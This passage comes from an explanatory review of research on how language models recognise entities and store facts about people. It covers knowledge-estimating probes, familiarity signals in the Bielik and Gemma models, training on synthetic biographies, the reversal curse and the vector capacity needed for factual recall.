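The explanation covers why the model answers at all, but not which answer it gives, so it doesn't imply that errors favour famous people. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested models on questions with two scientists as candidates. The wrong candidate was the more famous one in 61% of all questions, but in only 45% to 57% of those where the model hallucinated. If models simply favoured the better-known name, the share among hallucinations would have been above 61%.

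The Karpathy case is one prompt in one model. To find out how common such errors are, researchers would need to test a model on many people about whom it can recall some facts but not others. They would also need to check whether stronger recognition features predict more invented answers to the questions it can't answer.

### Estimating how much a model knows

A signal that only separates known from unknown can't distinguish Karpathy from Jordan. Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, tried to predict how much a model knows about an entity. Their probe, KEEN, uses the vector at the final name token in the short prompt "This document describes [name]", averaged over three layers about three-quarters of the way through the model. It estimates the share of questions about the entity that the model will answer correctly:

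estimated accuracy = σ(θ·z)

where z is the averaged vector after rescaling, θ is a learned direction and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Pythia 12B answered 67% of 12 questions about George Washington correctly, so a perfect probe would give him θ·z ≈ 0.7, because σ(0.7) ≈ 0.67.

The data came from 3,472 PopQA entities with an average of 5.3 questions each. For entities left out of the training, the estimates correlated with the model's accuracy at 0.58 to 0.68 in six models, including GPT-2 XL, Pythia 12B and Llama 2 13B. Wikipedia page views correlated with accuracy at only 0.25 to 0.32. Probes trained on biographies predicted the share of correct statements in new biographies, with correlations of 0.77 in Pythia 12B and 0.66 in Vicuna 13B.

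Raw page views are a weak baseline because a few very popular pages dominate them. With a logarithmic measure of popularity, the correlation for Vicuna's biographies rose to 0.65, almost the same as the probe's 0.64, though the probe did better in the other tests. A correlation of 0.64 explains only about 41% of the variation between entities.

The probe's estimates change with what a model has learned. Gottesman and Geva fine-tuned Llama 2 7B separately on Wikipedia paragraphs about each of 20 entities. On average, accuracy on the chosen entity rose by 0.16 and the estimate by 0.18. Accuracy on other entities fell, from 0.50 to 0.24 for 85 of them, but their estimates barely changed. When the researchers took the vectors for these 85 names from an intermediate layer and inserted them just before the last layer, skipping the layers between, accuracy returned almost to its original level.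 The vectors still held the facts, as the probe had indicated, but the later layers were failing to recall them.

KEEN still wouldn't prevent the mistake about Karpathy. It may predict that a model will answer 55% of questions about Napoleon correctly, but not whether the model will correctly name the military academy he attended.

### Newer models and little-known people

The gap between recognition and knowledge is especially wide in small models. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tested four sizes of Bielik, a Polish model family, with 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure but real ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka used a linear probe on the vector at the last token of the question to try to separate the famous names from the invented ones. The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random famous name above a random invented one, so 0.5 is chance. The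 last two columns show the number of famous athletes for whom all five of the model's sampled answers passed.

| Bielik model | Probe score | All answers fully correct | All answers correct on key facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.991 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5B | 1.000 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7B | 0.990 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11B | 0.997 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

A probe on the smallest model separated famous names from invented ones almost perfectly. It separated famous athletes from obscure real ones just as easily, so it wasn't merely detecting odd-looking names. Yet the model rarely described the famous athletes without errors. A typical mistake was to identify the athlete correctly but invent an achievement. The count of error-free descriptions is somewhat too low, because some answers that hit the length limit were also counted as failures.

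These errors have a different cause from the one about Karpathy. The four models had a signal for familiarity, but they declined only 2 of 2,520 questions, whether the athlete was famous, obscure or invented. Recognition therefore can't have caused these errors by switching off a refusal.

Brzezinka (2026) tested twelve models in a follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, and again found that the link to refusal depends on the model. The largest models from the Bielik, PLLuM and Qwen3 families never declined in 1,600 answers each, although probes could separate real from invented names in all three. Gemma 4 12B declined in 52% to 64% of its answers about real people but only 3% of those about cities, so it seems to have learned to be cautious about biographies in particular.

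Steering Gemma 4's activations towards "unfamiliar" raised refusals for famous athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering them towards "familiar" lowered refusals for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to 0%, and the model wrote fluent biographies of the invented ones. Random directions of the same size only produced broken text. However, Brzezinka steered at every token and tested the direction on the same athletes used to derive it, so Che and Li's question about normal activation strengths remains open for this model too.

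Familiarity can also be a matter of degree. In the Bielik models, the probe's score for real entities rose with their Wikipedia page views (correlations of 0.35 to 0.57), but in Gemma 4 and Qwen3 the correlation was at most 0.11. Further training on Polish text appears to produce this pattern, since it raised the correlation from 0.19 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.36 in the PLLuM model built on it.

*When the Text Is Silent* (2026) found that three recent models recognised nearly all the public figures tested, including those in the least-viewed third, and reliably matched slightly misspelled names to the right person. A misspelling such as "Michael Joordan", which activated Gemma 2's unknown latent, may therefore no longer be a good stand-in for an unknown name.

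Models often fail to recognise less prominent people. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 models about 4,685 people, tools and other entities, giving each name with a short description. A model got credit only for a specific, correct fact that the description didn't give away. Scores for invented people were at most 2%. On average, 92% of the models recognised a named machine-learning method, 40% recognised a working researcher and 12% recognised a gold medallist from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Only 9% recognised an engineer listed as an author of GPT-5's system card, evidently because being one name on a long list leaves little for a model to recall.

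Models may have trouble distinguishing obscure real people from invented ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that models treat concepts that don't exist much like rare ones that do. A user can't settle the matter by asking the model. When Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew an unknown entity, it leaned towards "yes", and steering changed this only slightly. Li and Shi found that models' reports of whether they recognised a name followed how well known the name is in general, not what the particular model could recall about the person.

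## Learning facts about invented people

Researchers who study a finished model rarely know how often a fact about someone appeared in its training data, or in what words. If a model can give Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, it may have learned this from a biography or from the same question paired with its answer. To remove this uncertainty, researchers invent people, write biographies of them and train a model on those biographies. They then know every fact in the training data and its number of *exposures*, which is how many times the fact appears during training.

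In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people with names such as Anya Briar Forger. Each has a birth date, birth city, university, subject of study, employer and city of work. They drew these at random, except the city of work, which follows from the employer, so a model can't guess any of them from a person's name. Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence uses one of about 50 templates. A later part of the series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), counts 50⁶ × 6! possible biographies per person, or about 11 trillion, so a model can see a fact 1,000 times without reading the same biography twice.

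### One biography or several

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch. At first they gave it one biography per person, always with the birth date first and the city of work last. The model learned to reproduce these texts almost perfectly. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people and tested it on the other half. It answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly and did best on birth dates, at 33%. Larger models and more training didn't solve the problem, but changing the biographies did.

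| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five with different wording, in the same order | 41% |
| Five with the same sentences in different orders | 70% |
| Five with different wording and different orders | 96.6% |

To find out why, the researchers trained probes on the last layer's vectors at the positions just before each attribute in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, a probe for the employer was about 2% accurate until the position just before the employer's name, where its accuracy rose to almost 100%. With five varied biographies per person, it was already 99.9% accurate before the first attribute, when the model had read little more than the person's name.

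If a biography always appears with the same wording and order, the employer always follows the same birth date, university and subject. The model can learn that someone born on October 2, 1996, who studied communications at MIT, works for Meta, without linking Meta to Anya Briar Forger. A question about her employer contains none of those details. When the order and wording vary, her name is the only reliable clue, so the model learns to link the employer to her name.

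A second probe received only the name. Across the training sets, its accuracy closely matched the model's accuracy on questions. Both kinds of probe included a small trainable change to the embeddings, so they were not strictly linear. They read only the last layer, so they don't show which layers add the attributes.

Varied biographies of some people can also help a model recall facts about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each to the training data and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Accuracy on people with a single biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about those people had not changed. Training on the celebrities had apparently taught the model to store facts at a person's name, and it did this for everyone else too. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books didn't have this effect. Real training data contain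 many retellings of famous lives, which may help models recall facts about obscure people who appear in only a few texts.

### A plateau before the first facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tracked this kind of learning during training. They trained an eight-layer model on similar biographies and held back some sentence templates for each person, so that they could test recall without counting memorized sentences as knowledge. They compared the model's loss with the lowest loss possible using only the overall frequency of each attribute, with no information about individuals. If there were 300 equally common universities, that baseline would be ln 300 ≈ 5.7.

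The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned which attributes were common, and its loss reached the baseline. The loss then stayed there for a period nearly proportional to the number of people. The model began to learn who had attended which university only after this plateau.

The model was still changing during the plateau. Zucchet and colleagues saved a model's attention patterns at different stages and imposed them on a new model throughout its training. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. In the researchers' explanation, the model must first learn to attend to the name when it predicts an attribute. Until then, the training signal from predicting the wrong university goes mostly to irrelevant tokens, so the MLP layers learn little about what to add at the name. Attribute extraction therefore has to develop partly before enrichment can.

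Mentioning some people more often than others shortened the plateau. When the frequency of the person ranked i was proportional to i^−α, the plateau was shortest for α between 0.6 and 0.8. At α = 0.7, the most common person appears about 126 times as often as the thousandth. But the model then learned the rare people more slowly. It did better when it trained first on a small group and then on everyone equally. Celebrities help partly because they let the model develop its attention patterns sooner.

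As soon as the model began to learn facts about people in the training data, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen, though it was less confident than about people it knew. Within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning on new people, it lost much of what it knew about the original people and learned little about the new ones. Its attention patterns barely changed, and an MLP without attention layers behaved similarly on a simplified task, so the new facts had probably overwritten old ones in the MLP layers. By contrast, Gottesman and Geva found that after they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, the vectors at the names still held facts that the model could no longer recall. Their model was much larger and learned about only one new entity at a time, which may explain the difference.

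### Mixing biographies with questions

Varied biographies are not the only remedy. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half of the people into the original training data, the model answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, even with one fixed biography each. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, investigated why, using three pretrained models with about three to four billion parameters. They invented 10,000 people with one biography each and again tested the models on people whose questions they had left out of the training. In a short version of the paper from March 2026, Zhang and colleagues give these results for Llama 3.2 3B:

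| Attribute, in the order of the biography | Biographies first, then questions | Both mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| **Average** | **35.9%** | **74.7%** |

Both versions of the model could complete the biographies. But without mixing, accuracy fell steeply for attributes further from the name. Blood type was an exception, probably because it is easier to guess.

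The researchers compared the vector the model uses to predict a person's job in the biography with the one it uses to predict the job after a question. In the part of the vector space relevant to recall, the two were similar for 76% of people after mixed training and 20% after two-stage training. Mixed training also pushed both vectors in nearly the same direction at each step, so a change that helped the model complete the biography usually helped it answer the question.

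The main obstacle was that the question lacked the long text between the name and the job, much as in Allen-Zhu and Li's fixed biographies. The question format mattered less. When the team shortened the biography to "Meghan Charles was involved in work as", a probe recovered the job about as often as it did from the question. *Synthetic Mixed Training* (2026) turns the idea into a practical method for teaching models new documents.

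A model can also learn how to answer a type of prompt before it learns the facts. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained one copy of Pythia 410M on the capitals of invented countries in five formats, including questions and dialogue. They trained another copy only on statements such as "The capital of A is B". Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from identical statements. Given the list format "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen, the first copy produced 97.7% of the new capitals and the second 0.0%. Practice with wrong capitals still raised accuracy to 63.9%, and practice with currencies raised it to 90.0%, so the model had learned a way of responding to the prompt that carried over to new facts. When the researchers trained on five relations together, the gap was smaller for birth years, at 98.2% against 34.4%.

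The failure here occurred at the end of the prompt. Copying the vector at the last position before the answer from a successful format into the list format raised the second model's accuracy from 0.0% to 96.3%. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect. A model can therefore fail to recall a fact either because it never attached the fact to the name or because the vector at the last position is not suited to extracting it.

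### From the description back to the name

Even varied biographies don't teach a model to name a person from a fact about them. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented celebrities such as Daphne Barrington, "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always gave the name first, and another always gave the description first. Each fact appeared in 30 different wordings.

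| Order in training | Accuracy in the same order | Accuracy in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These results are for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters, and smaller ones failed in the same way. When the models had learned a fact with the name first and the prompt gave the description, they assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. The training data also included facts about other celebrities in both orders, so the models had examples of how to reverse a fact. They had no trouble reversing a fact when the original statement was in the prompt, so the problem concerns facts stored in the weights.

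Berglund and colleagues suggest a cause that fits the account of enrichment. When a model learns to predict the film after "Daphne Barrington", training changes what its MLP layers add at the end of her name. That step doesn't train the model to add her name at the end of the film's title, where it would need it to answer the reverse question.

The same gap appears with real people. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Asked about the parents of 1,000 celebrities, it identified a parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. Asked the reverse question about each pair, it named the child in 33% of cases, even though one right answer in ten attempts counted as a success. The comparison favours the first direction because it includes only pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in that direction. Training may also have made GPT-4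 avoid questions about private individuals, but this can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 1 models without such training showed a similar gap.

Calderon and colleagues found that newer models still have more trouble with reversed questions. Large training sets probably contain many facts in both orders, which would hide the problem for well-known people.

### Teaching the reverse direction

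The most direct remedy is to train on reversed text. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text forwards and backwards while keeping names intact. This greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

Another approach is to hide words and train the model to fill them in. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tried this on the invented celebrities. They presented half of the facts in both orders and used the other half for testing. BERT-Large, an older model that can attend to words on both sides of a gap, answered 86.4% of the reversed questions correctly. Gemma 3 4B, which reads from left to right, reached 45.0% when each training text came after a copy of itself with some words hidden, compared with almost zero after ordinary training. Both scores fell to 0% if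 the researchers never hid the celebrity's name, so the training had to include predicting the name.

That practice did not seem to give the models a single representation that works for a fact in both directions. The vectors for a fact and its reverse were far apart. A linear probe also couldn't reliably tell whether a step led from a fact to its reverse or to certain other facts. Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably store two separate entries, although a nonlinear link between them remains possible.

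Training a model to fill in hidden words doesn't ensure that it links facts to names, either. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a BERT-like model this way on their invented biographies, it did poorly on attributes made up of several related words. For example, the model could fill in "Bellevue" from the neighbouring "WA" without using the person's name.

Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, added statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These give no new information about whom Alice married, but they raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversed facts from almost zero to as much as 50%. The team also proved why this can work in a simplified one-layer transformer. If this transformer learns only that Alice's husband is Bob, and similar facts about other couples, it gives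 every possible wife the same score when asked who Bob's wife is. With the added statements, it gives Alice the highest score. The proof relies on the idealised assumption that the vectors for "husband" and "wife" are exact opposites.

Researchers are still discussing the deeper cause. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, attribute the failure to inconsistent and entangled representations of the same concept, and report a different model design that avoids it.

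### How many facts fit in one vector

All these results concern what training puts into the vector at a name. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, calculated how large that vector has to be. In their setting there are N subjects and R relations, such as birthplace and workplace, and each subject has one attribute for each relation. They prove that a one-layer transformer can recall all N × R facts if its vectors have

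d = 6R log N + 1 dimensions

The subject's embedding holds the sum of R attribute vectors, each in its own block of dimensions. A small MLP uses the relation to select the matching block.

A simplified version with two relations and four cities shows how this works. Let the cities have the codes

Paris = (1, 1), Rome = (1, −1), Oslo = (−1, 1), Lima = (−1, −1)

Anna was born in Rome and works in Oslo, so her embedding is (1, −1, −1, 1), with her birthplace in the first two coordinates and her workplace in the last two. For each coordinate x, the MLP computes

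ReLU(x + 2g − 2) − ReLU(−x + 2g − 2)

where g is 1 if the question is about that block and 0 if it isn't. When g = 1, the result is x, and when g = 0, it is 0. A question about Anna's birthplace therefore turns her vector into (1, −1, 0, 0). Adding the two blocks together gives (1, −1), whose dot products with the city codes are 2 for Rome, 0 for Paris and Lima, and −2 for Oslo.

The MLP contains no facts about Anna, and adding another person only requires a new embedding. Each extra coordinate in a block doubles the number of possible codes, so the dimension grows with the logarithm of N. With six relations and natural logarithms, the formula gives about 250 dimensions for 1,000 subjects and about 500 for a million. The facts still take up a lot of space in the embedding table, since a million embeddings of that size contain 500 million numbers.

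The researchers then trained small transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects to see whether they would learn this solution. With 128 dimensions, the models memorised up to 16 relations perfectly. When the researchers fixed the embeddings at random values, so that the models had to store the facts in their other weights, the models needed at least 512 dimensions to memorise 16 relations.

In another test, the team froze a trained MLP, invented a new set of facts and calculated embeddings to hold them. The MLP recalled many of the new facts without further training, so it had learned a general way to select an attribute. Models with too few dimensions also failed in the way the theory predicts. With 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions, 78–84% of their errors came from giving another attribute of the right subject, like answering with Anna's workplace when asked for her birthplace.

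Questions that combine several facts require far more capacity. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" in one pass, the model needs either a very wide MLP or an embedding that holds the answers to every possible chain of relations, which means R² answers for two-step questions. If the model can write the wife's name first, it can then look up her mother, and the embedding needs to hold little more than the answers to single questions. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why reasoning improves recall. It can't explain all the improvement, because reasoning also helps with questions that don't require a chain of facts.

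The theorem makes several assumptions that don't hold for real names. Each subject is a single token with its own embedding, whereas "Michael Jordan" is two tokens that also appear in other people's names. A real model has to compute a vector for the combination in its early layers, which is the step that Google DeepMind's team could not explain in Pythia. The theorem also assumes that facts are random and that no two subjects have the same attribute for a given relation, although thousands of real athletes play basketball. Real models could save space by using such patterns. The theorem also doesn't account for how often each fact appears in the training data.

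To look for the same structure in real models, the team trained linear probes at the final name token in five models with up to 14 billion parameters. They scored each probe by the average of 1/rank, where rank is the correct answer's position in the probe's list, so first place counts as 1 and second as 0.5. For facts about people, the score was 0.44 at the token embeddings and 0.69 at the best layer. This agrees with the evidence that layers gradually add attributes to the name, but it doesn't show that real models select them the way the small ones do.

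*Predictable Confabulations* (2026) examines the effect of frequency, which the theorem leaves out, by testing how well 16 models recall scholarly references. Accuracy followed an S-shaped curve based on the model's size and how much the training data covered the topic, which explained about 60% of the variation. Larger models improved mainly on less-cited topics.
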